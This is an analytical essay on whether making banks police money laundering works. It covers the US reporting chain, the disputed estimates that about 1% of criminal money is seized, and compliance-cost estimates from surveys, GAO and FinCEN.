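# Does Making Banks Police Money Laundering Work, and Is It Worth the Cost?

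## What banks must do, and what it would mean for the system to work

Money laundering is the practice of disguising money from crime so that its owner can spend it without attracting suspicion. Textbook accounts divide it into stages, and ICAS's *AML Awareness* (2019), a short guide for Scottish accountants, lists three: placement, layering and integration. For example, a cocaine dealer who owns a car wash might pay his drug cash into the bank along with the car wash's real takings (placement), wire some of it to a company abroad against an invoice for machinery that nobody delivered (layering), and have that company buy him a flat (integration). ICAS lists car washes among the businesses best suited to this because they have few variable costs. A car wash buys little for each car it cleans, so its purchases are less likely to expose fake sales than a restaurant's food purchases are.

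The legal meaning can be much broader. *What is money laundering?*, an explainer from the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, defines criminal money as laundered once somebody has concealed, disguised or transferred it. Under that definition, the dealer is a launderer from his first deposit, regardless of the flat.

Banks see the deposits from a cocaine sale that police seldom witness. Lawyers call the sale the predicate crime, meaning the offence that produced the money. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules make use of what banks can see by requiring private firms to check customers, watch transactions and report suspicions of criminal money. Placing these duties on private firms, under threat of penalty, is a form of deputization. *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (Ferwerda, 2018) cites the usual premise that laundering will show up as some unusual transaction, which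 banks can spot through their "inside knowledge" of payments. According to the same cited passage, however, picking the illegal payments out of the mass of legal ones is an immense task.

The model of making banks police money laundering is largely American. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap) traces it to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, in which Congress required financial institutions to keep records of accounts and to report cash transactions above $10,000. Banks still file these currency transaction reports (CTRs) whether or not anything looks wrong, and Congress has never adjusted the threshold for inflation. The banking industry sued over whether the government could use banks this way, civil libertarians sued over privacy, and the Supreme Court sided with the government in a series of split decisions. Congress made laundering itself a federal crime in 1986. In 1989 the G7 countries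 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international anti-money-laundering (AML) standards and reviews countries' compliance with them.

Drugs were the first concern at both levels. After the attacks of September 2001, terrorist finance became a concern too, and Congress imposed customer checks that banks had long resisted. The duties also spread beyond banks. The US Treasury confirmed in 2013 that they covered businesses dealing in virtual currencies. In Europe, the AML supervisors that Ferwerda's project surveyed in the early 2010s included bar associations and a Swedish board for estate agents. The United States demanded less of the professions, and FATF complained in 2016 that American lawyers, accountants and estate agents had too few obligations.

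### One payment through the chain

Nearly every country now has a framework based on FATF's forty recommendations. The details below are American.

The car wash is a company, so when it opens its account the bank must identify everyone who owns 25% or more of it, plus one person who controls or manages it. As of November 2026, the bank must verify that these people are who they claim to be, but not that they really own the company (National Law Review, *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule*). It can take the customer's word on ownership unless it knows of facts that give it reason to doubt it. A dealer who registers the car wash in his cousin's name may well pass. The bank also can't look up the real owner in a federal register of American companies. In August 2026 the government permanently exempted US companies from reporting their owners to the register, and it will delete what US persons had already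 submitted (Foley Hoag, *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies*, 2026). The bank pays for the identity checks and decides whether to take the customer, while honest customers face extra paperwork and delay.

The bank then monitors transactions with software that compares them with fixed rules, or with the past behaviour of the customer and of similar customers. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual for US bank examiners, gives examples such as filters for cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, or for repeated sums of about $3,000 that add up to $30,000 within fifteen days. These patterns matter because customers who want to avoid a CTR keep their deposits below $10,000. This is called structuring, and is itself illegal. If the dealer deposits $9,000 at a time, a filter that reacts only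 to daily cash above $10,000 will miss him. The bank's managers choose the thresholds, examiners judge whether they are reasonable, and the bank pays for the system and for the staff who deal with its output.

If the filter catches the deposits and the $60,000 wire to the machinery company a week later, it generates an alert. The alert means only that the activity falls outside the expected pattern. An inheritance or the sale of a house can also trigger one. An alert or report about lawful activity is a false positive, and precision is the share of alerts that concern real wrongdoing. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all customers or transactions that are illicit. When the base rate is tiny, even a good filter will mostly flag honest people.

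A bank employee then reviews the alert. She can check the turnover the car wash declared when it opened the account, search the press, and perhaps ask about the machinery. She does not have to prove or even identify a crime, because investigation is the job of law enforcement. An officer or a committee then uses her findings to decide whether to report. The FFIEC manual calls this "an inherently subjective judgment" and directs examiners to focus on the bank's process more than on individual decisions. It also says banks should record why they chose not to report. But in answers published in October 2025, regulators clarified that neither the Act nor its regulations require such a record, according to KPMG's summary.

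If the decision is yes, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), which many countries call a suspicious transaction report. The legal test appears in the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the online text of the federal rule. A bank must report activity of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or somebody is trying to hide that it does;
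- the transaction is designed to evade the Bank Secrecy Act;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is not the sort this customer would normally make, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation.

The last of these is very wide. It requires no sign of a particular crime, only a payment that the bank has examined and cannot explain. The bank must report within 30 days of detecting the relevant facts, not of the alert, or within 60 days if it has no suspect. It may not tell the customer about the report. Since September 2026, regulators have made clear that a bank may still talk to the customer about possible fraud as long as it keeps the report's existence secret (Jarvis 2026, *Banks Can Discuss Fraud Without Disclosing SARs*).

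The law protects a bank from civil liability for filing a report, but the bank can be penalized for failing to file, so a cautious compliance officer has an obvious reason to report doubtful cases. Filing does not oblige the bank to drop the customer. Police sometimes want a suspect's account kept open so they can watch it, and they can ask for this in writing, but the bank decides.

The SAR goes to the financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national office that receives and analyses firms' reports. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Taxpayers fund the work from this point on. The Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* (2026) puts the bureau's budgetary resources for fiscal 2025 at about $299.5 million. FinCEN received almost 28 million filings in fiscal 2024, including automatic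 cash reports as well as SARs. It stores the reports, analyses some of them and gives law enforcement agencies access.

An investigator who finds the car wash there still has to decide whether it is worth pursuing. She may already know about the dealer from an informant, or she may never have heard of him. If she builds a case, the prosecutor may not charge laundering. Irish officials told Ferwerda's team that they normally leave it out when they are already prosecuting the predicate crime, because it complicates matters needlessly. A count of laundering convictions would therefore miss a drug conviction that began with a bank's report.

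The state can meanwhile seize or freeze the flat temporarily. Confiscation, which is permanent, normally requires a court order. The public pays for the police, the court and any prison term, and the state keeps what it confiscates. The bank paid for everything up to the filing but gets no share.

### Three ways to do good, and three measures

The chain could be worth having because it takes criminals' money. The natural measure of this is the recovery rate, which is the value of criminal assets seized or confiscated in a year divided by the estimated criminal proceeds of that year. But this rate includes assets that a court could have taken without a bank's help, such as the dealer's flat if detectives had caught him selling cocaine. Ferwerda met this problem when he tried to count confiscations as a benefit in weighing the policy's costs against its benefits. In the three countries that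 gave him figures, most laundering convictions were of people who had laundered the proceeds of their own crimes, and the state might have confiscated that money anyway. He therefore counted only a fraction of the confiscated money, equal to the share of convictions for laundering on someone else's behalf. The adjustment is crude, since it assumes that money divides in the same proportions as convictions, but without some such correction every euro that any court takes would count as a benefit of the rules.

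Evidence is a separate benefit. A report may start an investigation, lead to an accomplice or supply the evidence prosecutors need to convince a jury, even if nobody recovers any money. Measuring this benefit would require counting the cases whose course a report changed, and published figures rarely include that count. Judge and Kashyap cite the criminal investigators of the US tax authority, who reported in 2023 that in over 83% of the investigations they had recommended for prosecution during three years, the primary subject had a related filing under the Act. This figure doesn't show how often the filings helped, because with tens of millions of them a year, many people who handle a lot of cash will have one whether or not investigators learned anything new from it. Police could also demand bank records once they had a suspect, so the gain is the time saved and the information they would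 not have known to ask for. Judge and Kashyap conclude that without the regime law enforcement would be costlier and less effective. Their evidence makes that believable but doesn't show how large the difference is, and secrecy rules keep much of the relevant detail from outsiders.

The rules could also work by deterring crime. A drug dealer who has to run a car wash, pay tax on invented sales and pay a helper abroad keeps less of what he earns, and if the trouble is great enough, some people will leave the trade or never enter it. Measuring this effect would mean comparing the amount of predicate crime with and without the rules, while allowing for displacement, in which offenders move to another channel, place or method instead of giving up the crime. Ferwerda quotes the scholar Jackie Harvey as saying that people presume more regulation means less laundering but have not tested the idea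 on a wide scale, and he could not estimate the effect himself. Judge and Kashyap write that there is "no doubt" that the regime makes a difference in deterring crime. Their evidence is mostly investigators' use of reports, recovered assets and the enforcement of sanctions on Russia, and none of it compares crime rates.

Judge and Kashyap point out that a system that deterred nearly everyone would have little left to seize, while a poor one might still seize large sums if illicit flows were huge. This is mainly a problem when judging a system by the total amount seized. The recovery rate partly avoids this problem because crimes that never happen also drop out of the estimated proceeds, but that estimate is itself largely guesswork.

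"Without the rules" also needs defining. Banks would check some customers for their own protection anyway, and Harvey observes that many compliance costs are part of ordinary due diligence. Ferwerda distinguishes between evaluating whether starting the policy was a good idea and evaluating whether to continue it. The first has to include the cost of setting up FIUs, passing laws and training staff around the world. The second leaves those costs out because nobody can recover them. He chose the second as more useful to governments.

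### Goals that differ, and a number that can mean anything

Officials disagree about which of these benefits they are after. Ferwerda's team asked policy makers, practitioners and prosecutors across the European Union what the policy was for. Some said it was to reduce money laundering. Others named fighting crime in general, fighting drug crime or tax evasion, confiscating assets, or making sure that crime does not pay. Still others said the aim was to comply with FATF's recommendations or implement EU directives, which can be fully achieved without reducing laundering.

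In the United States, Congress also widened the stated purpose of the Bank Secrecy Act in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, adding the protection of the financial system and national security from harm. The fact sheet for a reform that FinCEN proposed in April gives the purposes as "identifying, preventing, and reporting financial crime" (FinCEN, 2026). Because reporting is something banks do, counting it as a purpose makes it easy to mistake activity for results. The reform was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

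The most readily available number is the count of reports, and Ferwerda shows how little it reveals. A rise could mean that there is more laundering to find. It could mean less laundering, if better detection has made the country unattractive to criminals. Or laundering could be unchanged while banks have become better at noticing it. The arithmetic is simple:

reports = (laundering transactions × share that banks catch) + reports about lawful activity

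A rise in the number of reports doesn't show whether laundering or detection has increased. Suppose a country has 1,000 laundering transactions a year, and its banks report 10% of them and make no mistaken reports. That produces 100 reports. If there are 150 the next year, laundering may have grown to 1,500 transactions with detection still at 10%. Laundering may also have fallen to 750 transactions while detection doubled to 20%, or stayed at 1,000 while detection rose to 15%. Or both could be unchanged, with nervous banks filing 50 reports on innocent customers.

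US banks and other firms filed about 280,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2002 and 3.6 million in 2022. Judge and Kashyap consider defensive filing, a real increase in fraud and better detection technology as explanations, and note that more kinds of firm now have to file. They cannot tell from the available data which matters most.

Some people want compute providers, the firms that rent out or operate the chips behind AI systems, to enforce limits on AI. They look to banks' record on money laundering because compute providers would have to watch their own customers for wrongdoing that the state cannot easily see, as banks have done for half a century.

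## How much criminal money is seized

People usually claim that the authorities take about 1% of criminal money, or less. This claim is based on figures from two organisations that measured different things. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) compared seizures worldwide with the amount laundered worldwide and got about 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, compared confiscations in the EU with the income of the EU's illegal markets and got 1.1%. Europol's rate for assets seized but not yet confiscated was 2.2%, and it later calculated a rate as high as 4.4%. By any of these estimates, criminals keep nearly all their money, though the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest.

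### A world total made of older estimates

UNODC's *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011) put the worldwide proceeds of all crime in 2009 at about $2.1 trillion, or 3.6% of world GDP, and the part available for laundering through the financial system at $1.6 trillion, or 2.7%. UNODC calculated both figures from earlier estimates, which it expressed as shares of GDP, averaged and applied to 2009 GDP.

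The $2.1 trillion is the average of two numbers, judging by the arithmetic in UNODC's summary table. One starts from national estimates for six rich countries, which average 2.5% of GDP, excluding tax evasion. Italy's estimate is 7.7%, and none of the others exceeds 2.3%. Without Italy, the average is 2.0%. Most of the Italian figure comes from SOS Impresa, an association that business owners in Palermo founded to resist protection rackets. UNODC replaced the association's €60 billion figure for drug income, which it thought was probably a gross overestimate (a study by drug researchers put it at €11.4 billion), but kept its figures for other crimes. UNODC then multiplied the six-country average by 1.4 to get 3.5%, because crime seems to be larger relative to the economy in poorer countries.

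The other number, 3.6%, is the average of published estimates of the worldwide turnover of organised crime, which range from 0.9% to 9.5% of world GDP. The highest is John Walker's for 1998, and his later estimate, for 2001, is 3.4%. Walker was also one of the two people who prepared the UNODC study. UNODC gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 4.4% around the average, but the estimates aren't independent measurements of the same thing. Walker's later figure, for example, builds partly on the work of Friedrich Schneider, whose own estimates are also included in the average. The interval therefore mostly shows how much a small group of researchers disagree with each other, and they could all be wrong in the same direction.

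The $1.6 trillion estimate has four inputs. Three are close to 2.5% of GDP, and all three are based on the assumption that criminals launder roughly 70% of what they take in. FATF first assumed that share for drug money in the late 1980s. UNODC looked for better evidence and found a handful of estimates, a sample it called "very small and biased". One of them, for Australia, ranged from 5% to 76% depending on the crime.

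The fourth input is 3.6%, from Raymond Baker, who founded the campaign group Global Financial Integrity. About two thirds of Baker's total is commercial money that crosses borders through mispriced trade, abusive transfer pricing and fake transactions, mostly to avoid tax. The UN Information Service's press release *UNODC Estimates that Criminals may have Laundered US$ 1.6 Trillion in 2009* (2011) described the $2.1 trillion as excluding tax evasion, but the $1.6 trillion beside it includes some. Leaving out Baker's 3.6% would lower the laundering total to about $1.4 trillion. His figures would still affect the result, because UNODC also derived its multiplier of 1.4 from them.

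UNODC warned readers to treat these figures with caution, with good reason. FATF brought experts together between 1996 and 2000 to produce a sounder world estimate, but Peter Reuter, who worked on the final study, acknowledged that the attempt failed for lack of data. UNODC's result also gains little support from falling within the International Monetary Fund's well-known range of 2% to 5% of world GDP. Michel Camdessus, then head of the Fund, gave that range in a 1998 speech without a published method.

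### Where the 0.2% comes from

To estimate how much money was seized, UNODC used a yearly US State Department survey and the accounts of two American forfeiture funds. These sources showed about $3.1 billion seized in connection with money laundering in 2010 or the latest year available. Dividing this by $1.6 trillion gives 0.2%.

Only 38 of the 62 countries in the State Department material contributed anything to the total. More than 80% of the money was seized in North America, which leaves about $600 million at most for the rest of the world. This is hard to believe, because Europol later estimated that EU countries alone seized or froze €2.4 billion a year in 2010–2014, over four times as much. Part of the difference may be that Europol asked about all criminal assets, while UNODC's total covers seizures connected with laundering. It could therefore miss cash that police found while arresting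 a dealer for selling drugs.

The 0.2% is therefore probably too low, but reaching 1% of $1.6 trillion would require $16 billion in seizures, about five times what UNODC found. Adding all of Europol's €2.4 billion, without subtracting any overlap, raises the share to just under 0.4%.

Older estimates for the United States were similarly low. Baker compared $250 million captured a year with about $250 billion of dirty money entering the country in the late 1990s, or 0.1%. Reuter and Edwin Truman compared $665 million of restitution and fines in 2001 with about $300 billion laundered. UNODC reports their result as 0.4%, but those figures give 0.2%, and fines aren't seized proceeds. The researcher Ronald Pol later put the worldwide rate at 0.1%.

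UNODC contrasts its own figure with drug seizures. Police and customs seize more than 20% of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40% of its cocaine, so UNODC asks whether launderers are "really so much smarter than drug traffickers". It blames countries that have signed up to the rules without implementing them properly. That may be part of the reason, but the comparison is unfair to the people who look for money. A customs officer who finds a kilo of cocaine in a container knows at once that it is illegal. A bank balance looks the same whether it came from selling cocaine or washing cars, and the state has to show where the money came from before keeping it.

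### Europol's two attempts

Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) surveyed the national offices that trace criminal property. Offices in 25 of the 28 member states responded. Twenty-one offices gave values for seized or frozen assets, but only 15 could say how much courts had finally confiscated.

To fill the gaps, Europol averaged each office's figures for 2010–2014 and dropped the highest and the lowest office. The rest had each seized or frozen an average of €96.3 million a year, which was 0.018% of the average GDP of the responding countries. Europol assumed that the same share held across the EU, which gave €2.4 billion a year. The same procedure for confiscation gave 0.009% of GDP, or €1.2 billion. Europol then divided both totals by the criminal income estimated by Transcrime, an Italian research centre, which put the revenue of illegal markets in the EU at about €110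 billion a year. This gave rates of 2.2% for seizing or freezing and 1.1% for confiscation.

Dropping the office with the highest figure greatly lowered the estimate. In each of the five years, the largest seizure figure from a single office was bigger than Europol's estimate for the entire EU. That figure ranged from €4.4 billion to €9.1 billion and averaged about €6.5 billion, which is about 6% of €110 billion even without the other offices' seizures.

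Europol was right to leave out the top office if that office reported the value of everything it held at the time instead of new seizures that year. A villa frozen in 2010 and still awaiting trial in 2014 would then be counted five times. Europol says some offices supplied this kind of "stock" data, but it doesn't name the top office or say which data were stocks, so an outsider can't check. In every year, the top confiscation figure also exceeded Europol's EU-wide estimate of €1.2 billion.

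Europol concludes that around half of all seized assets are ultimately confiscated, but it compared total seizures with total confiscations rather than following assets from seizure to judgment. Confiscation typically comes three to six years after seizure, so the confiscated assets had often been seized before the survey began. Fewer offices also answered the question about confiscation than the one about seizure. Some countries return seized money to victims before the final ruling, and the confiscation total excludes this money even though it was successfully recovered.

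Europol's *European Financial and Economic Crime Threat Assessment 2023* gives the next estimate. The 24 member states that reported figures seized at least €4.1 billion a year on average in 2020 and 2021. Europol says seizures had almost doubled since the earlier survey because police were focusing more on asset recovery. Seizures probably rose, but the size of the increase is doubtful because the two figures were calculated differently. The earlier one was a trimmed average scaled up to the whole EU, which then included Britain, while the later one was a minimum for the 24 countries that reported.

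Europol now used an estimate of €92 billion to €188 billion for criminal income from nine markets. It calculated that the authorities were seizing 4.4% of the lower figure or 2.2% of the higher one. It then concluded that the real share was below 2%, which is lower than both of those percentages.

Europol's reason is that even €188 billion must be an underestimate, because a single large operation in the EU had led to the seizure of almost €900 million. This is suggestive at best, since a haul that size could represent many years of accumulated profit and doesn't show how much other criminals in Europe earned. Still, criminal income wouldn't have to be much higher than estimated for the conclusion to hold. Seizures of €4.1 billion are less than 2% of any income above €205 billion, which is only 9% more than the top of the range, and the nine markets in the estimate can't cover every crime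 that makes money. But the €4.1 billion is also a minimum, and Europol adjusted only the income figure upward, so "below 2%" is a reasonable judgment, not a measurement.

| Estimate | Assets taken per year | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNODC, world, around 2010 | $3.1 billion seized | $1.6 trillion laundered | 0.2% |
| Europol, EU, 2010–2014 | €2.4 billion seized or frozen | €110 billion from illegal markets | 2.2% |
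| Europol, EU, 2010–2014 | €1.2 billion confiscated | €110 billion from illegal markets | 1.1% |
| Europol, EU, 2020–2021 | at least €4.1 billion seized | €92–188 billion from nine markets | 4.4% to 2.2% |

### Why the rates are more than tenfold apart

Most of the disagreement is about how much criminals earn. Take Europol's €2.4 billion for 2010–2014 and change only the denominator. Transcrime's €110 billion was about 0.9% of EU GDP, while UNODC put criminal proceeds at 3.6% of world GDP. If the second share held in the EU, proceeds would have been about €480 billion a year:

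€2.4 billion ÷ €110 billion = 2.2%

€2.4 billion ÷ €480 billion = 0.5%

The confiscation rate drops in the same way, from 1.1% to 0.25%, even though the amount confiscated is the same. UNODC's world share is probably too high for Europe, since UNODC's own average for six rich countries is 2.5%. Using 2.5% gives a seizure rate of about 0.7%.

This accounts for a factor of four. Much of the rest comes from the seizure estimates. Europol's was 0.018% of EU GDP, while UNODC's $3.1 billion was about 0.005% of world GDP. European police may well seize more than police elsewhere, but UNODC was also missing data from many countries. The gap would be wider if both had divided by the same thing. Europol divided by all illicit proceeds and UNODC by only the laundered part, which is smaller and so gives a higher rate. A Europol footnote mistakenly gives this difference as the reason Europol's percentages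 are higher than UNODC's.

The estimates also depend heavily on which crimes are counted. Transcrime's figure covers illegal markets, while UNODC tried to include all crime, including fraud and theft. In UNODC's national estimates, fraud alone is between 0.3% and 1.0% of GDP, and the upper end is as much as Transcrime's entire total. Tax evasion can make an even bigger difference. In the United States in 2000, criminal income was 2.3% of GDP without it and 8.0% with it, so the same seizures would give a recovery rate more than three times as high if tax evasion were left out.

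The share seized also depends on whether we count what criminals take in or what they have left after expenses. SOS Impresa estimates that Italian organised crime has an income of €135 billion and a profit of €78 billion after wages, bribes, lawyers and other costs. If the Italian police seized €1.35 billion, that would be 1.0% of the income or 1.7% of the profit. Europol is careless about this distinction, describing its €92–188 billion as both revenues and profits in the same sentence.

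A rate based on revenue also has a ceiling well below 100%, because a lot of the money is gone before anybody could seize it. UNODC estimated that wholesale cocaine traffickers had 92% of their gross profits available for laundering, but retail dealers only 46%. Its model assumed that dealers need an ordinary income to live on and can launder only what they earn above that. Police who arrest a street dealer can't recover last year's rent and groceries. (Some legal systems let a court order him to pay an equivalent sum, but he has to have the assets.)

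For the EU, "about 1%" fairly describes confiscation if one accepts the €110 billion estimate. Seizures are a larger share of the same illegal markets, and confiscation may be less than 1% of the proceeds of all crime. Worldwide, the evidence supports "well under 1%" for seizures, but very little evidence supports the exact figure of 0.2%.

### The figures from 2025 and 2026

No newer estimate has replaced these. When EU justice ministers met in Nicosia in January 2026, a working paper from the Cypriot presidency put organised crime's income in the EU at at least €139 billion a year and the confiscation rate below 2%, according to Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*. The €139 billion is almost exactly the middle of Europol's range for nine markets. But Europol's "below 2%" referred to seizures, and €4.1 billion seized would be 2.9% of €139 billion. If about half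 of that were eventually confiscated, as Europol's first survey suggested, the confiscation rate would be about 1.5%. The working paper's rate is therefore plausible, but it depends on old and rough inputs.

In November 2025, FATF (2025) said that more than 80% of jurisdictions have low or moderate effectiveness in asset recovery. That figure is based on assessors' ratings of countries and can't be converted into a share of criminal money seized. For that share, FATF cited Interpol and UNODC figures that suggest "a very low percentage". The trade publication Compliance Week then credited FATF with saying that authorities intercept 1 to 2% of a $4 trillion black economy (*FATF focus on criminal asset recovery points to a more investigatory role*). That would be $40 billion to $80 billion, at least thirteen times the seizures UNODC found. Seizures may have grown since 2010, but a figure like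 this isn't reliable enough to repeat without knowing which seizures it counts.

Belgium's figures for 2025 show how hard it is to get a clean total even for one small country. The Brussels Times' *Tackling crime in Belgium* reports that the federal police seized €195 million, slightly less than in 2024. That excludes money recovered through plea bargains, the market value of illegal goods, and whatever the finance ministry and the inspection services recovered. Another Brussels Times article has a headline about a record, *Record quantity of criminal assets seized in 2025* (2026), but it covers the national office that manages seized and confiscated assets. That office opened 12,239 new cases and passed €50.9 million to the treasury after direct confiscation.

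The €195 million seized and the €50.9 million confiscated were reported by different agencies, and many of the confiscated assets will have been seized in earlier years, so their ratio of about a quarter isn't the share of seized assets that Belgium confiscates. The figures also don't show what share of criminal proceeds Belgium recovers, because neither article compares them with an estimate of those proceeds.

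### What the rate leaves out

Even a reliable estimate of the recovery rate would include assets that the state could have taken without a bank's help. Europol reports that cash was the most commonly seized item in 2020–2021, ahead of bank accounts and vehicles. This suggests that a good deal of asset recovery happens away from banks, but it isn't proof. The police might have found cash in a car wash owner's flat because a bank's report led them to search it, and a frozen account might belong to somebody they had already arrested.

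There is no count of seizures by what led to them. Europol says that reports of suspicious transactions often lead to corruption investigations, but doesn't say how often. The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), which prosecutes crimes against the EU's finances, lists "cash or bank accounts" first among the assets it seized in 2025, combining the two categories that would be most useful to separate. Nobody knows, therefore, what share of criminal income was seized because of bank reports. It was 1.1% if the reports were essential to half of the €2.4 billion that Europol estimated, and 0.2% if they were essential to a tenth of it.

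The recovery rate can also understate the effect of the rules, because it doesn't count the crimes they prevent. Suppose criminals in a country earn €100 billion a year and the police seize €2 billion. If the government tightens the rules, half of the criminals give up, and income and seizures both fall by half, the recovery rate stays at 2% even though criminal income has fallen by €50 billion. The rate could even fall if those who gave up were mostly amateurs whose money was easy to find. The rate also excludes the cost of hiding the money that criminals keep, including launderers' fees.

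UNODC treats seizure as secondary. In the passage with the 0.2% figure, it writes that the key role of AML laws is to let the authorities follow money back to the underlying crime and dismantle the groups behind it.

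## What compliance costs, and who pays

Critics who consider the rules a waste often compare these small recoveries with a worldwide cost of more than $200 billion a year. (Ronald Pol has used $300 billion.) The $200 billion figure is shaky and comes from surveys by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products. For the United States, critics quote $59 billion from the same company, while FinCEN's estimates are all below $8 billion. Both sides' figures include nearly everything firms spend on compliance, even checks that many firms would make without the law.

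### A survey multiplied by the number of firms

LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *True Cost of Financial Crime Compliance Study* (2021) estimates that compliance cost financial firms $213.9 billion in 2020. The company surveyed 1,015 people who oversee compliance at banks, investment firms, asset managers and insurers. For each country, it multiplied the average yearly spending of firms of each type and size by the projected number of such firms, then added up the results, adjusting for firms with more than one compliance operation.

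The company calls this total global, but it covers only 26 countries and leaves out China, Japan and Australia, so a worldwide total calculated the same way would be higher. The regional figures add up to $217.3 billion, which exceeds the headline total by the $3.4 billion listed for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

A bigger problem is that each average is based on so few people. The British figures came from a separate study, which leaves about 40 respondents for each of the other 25 countries. LexisNexis divided firms into at least three types and four size classes. If the respondents were spread evenly, each group within a country would contain three or four people. One person who misremembers the budget, or who includes the fraud department in it, could shift the estimate for hundreds of firms.

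The German figure is especially hard to believe. LexisNexis put Germany's costs at $57.1 billion and America's at $35.2 billion, although the American economy was about five times as large. The gap arises because large German firms reported spending an average of $51.6 million each, compared with $20.5 million for large American firms. German firms may count more of their work as compliance, or the sample may have happened to include some very big spenders. LexisNexis attributes the gap to Germany's high number of financial institutions, but by its own account the United States has more.

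The figures also rise fast. In the 2021 report, American costs grew by a third in one year. Insurance Journal's *Annual Financial Crime Compliance Costs Rise to $49.9B for Financial Institutions* (2021) reports that the next LexisNexis total for the United States and Canada was 58% higher than the 2019 total. The pandemic created extra work for compliance departments, but surveying different respondents can also produce a jump like this.

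LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2023) put the worldwide cost of compliance at $206.1 billion, based on 1,181 respondents. That is almost $8 billion less than its total for 2020, yet the company reported in the same press release that costs had risen at nearly all institutions. The two totals probably differ in coverage, sample or exchange rates, so they aren't reliable evidence of a trend.

The $59 billion comes from the North American edition. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *True Cost of Financial Crime Compliance Study Reveals Organizations Prioritizing Cost Reduction* (2024) puts the cost at $61 billion for the United States and Canada together, based on a study the company commissioned from Forrester Consulting. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites that edition for the $59 billion and presents the figure as the yearly cost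 of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act. If $59 billion is the American part of the $61 billion, only $2 billion is left for Canada, whose costs LexisNexis had put at $6.8 billion for 2020. The company's surveys cover all financial crime compliance, including sanctions screening, so the Act can't account for the whole figure. Mayer Brown's *FinCEN Issues Request for Information on AML Compliance Costs* (2025) likewise cites a 2024 survey, presumably this one, for more than $60 billion a year in AML costs.

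LexisNexis has a commercial interest in high estimates of compliance costs. It uses the North American study for marketing, for example in LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Is Your Organization Ready To Tackle The Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance?* (2024), a quiz that lets compliance staff compare their firm with others. The 2021 report also concludes that firms that had invested in technology coped better with regulation and the pandemic. The respondents have a stake too, since compliance managers rarely benefit from reporting low costs. These interests don't prove the figures wrong, but they are a reason to want better ones.

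Oxford Economics produced *The True Cost of Compliance* (2024) with LexisNexis, so it isn't an independent check for Britain. It extrapolates from a survey of 254 senior compliance executives and finds that costs rose by 12% in 2023.

### Eleven banks, item by item

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, used a more careful method in a 2020 report. It added up what 11 banks and credit unions each spent in 2018 on staff time, software and outside services to meet each legal requirement. Each institution's total ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million.

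GAO included the time that tellers and branch managers spend on compliance, which the budget of a bank's AML department may not include. GAO estimated one bank's compliance costs at about $15 million, while the department's entire budget was about $13 million. GAO left out office space, sanctions screening and fines. The federal government imposed about $5.2 billion in penalties for AML violations from 2009 to 2015, or roughly $740 million a year. Leaving out fines makes sense when estimating the cost to society, because a fine only moves money from shareholders to the government, but fines are still a cost to the banks.

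The banks GAO studied spent far more on looking for suspicious activity than on reporting it. On average, about 83% of their SAR costs came from monitoring transactions and investigating alerts, and about 7% from completing and filing the reports. The banks' average cost per SAR ranged from about $300 to about $18,000. The bank with the highest average filed only two SARs, both about possible fraud involving older customers, and each took about 80 hours.

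A CTR costs a bank about $7. American banks filed nearly 14 million of them in 2018, at a total cost of about $100 million. Some people in the industry want Congress to raise the $10,000 reporting threshold, and FinCEN estimated that a $20,000 threshold would have cut banks' CTRs by around 65%. That would save about $64 million a year, which is small compared with any estimate of the total cost of compliance.

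Compliance accounted for about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest institutions and about 0.6% at the three largest. But the type of customer can matter even more than size. One credit union with assets of $101–200 million served money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, and filed 17,691 currency transaction reports. It spent 4.9% of its operating expenses on compliance, while a community bank with more than twice the assets spent 0.4%.

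Small banks bear a heavier burden because some compliance tasks cost almost the same however many customers a bank has. For example, every bank needs somebody to test its AML programme independently. The nine smaller institutions in GAO's study hired outside auditors for this, at an average cost of about $14,000. That would be $14 per customer for a bank with 1,000 customers, and 14 cents per customer for a bank with 100,000. Identity checks don't explain the heavier burden, because the two smallest credit unions in the study spent $7 and $8 on checking each new account, while the largest bank spent $44.

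Larger banks spend more on audits, but not in proportion to their size. One community bank in the study spent $14,765 on its audit and trained 109 employees in AML rules, or $135 per trained employee. The two largest banks spent about $400,000 and $600,000 on theirs and trained 9,101 and 11,506 employees, so they spent at most $66 per trained employee.

Small institutions also do checks by hand that others do with software. About every two weeks, FinCEN sends banks a list of people under investigation, and they must check whether any of them are customers. One credit union, which had only seven employees to train, searched its records name by name. The searches took about eight hours per list, or 224 hours for the 28 lists sent in 2018, and made up nearly a third of its AML costs. Most of the others needed an hour or less per list.

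GAO cautions against generalising from the 11 institutions it studied. It didn't assess the quality of their AML programmes, so a cheap programme in its tables could be a bad one. It also chose institutions that had not recently faced formal enforcement. The study offers little evidence about the largest American banks, which have well over ten times as many employees as the largest bank in it.

### FinCEN's several billion

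FinCEN (2026) says in the rule it proposed in April that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act may cost several billion dollars a year. In 2024 it estimated the cost of anti-money-laundering programmes and suspicious activity reports at $5.1–7.5 billion. Its new estimate for banks and credit unions alone is $3.7–5.4 billion, with an average of $598,700 per institution.

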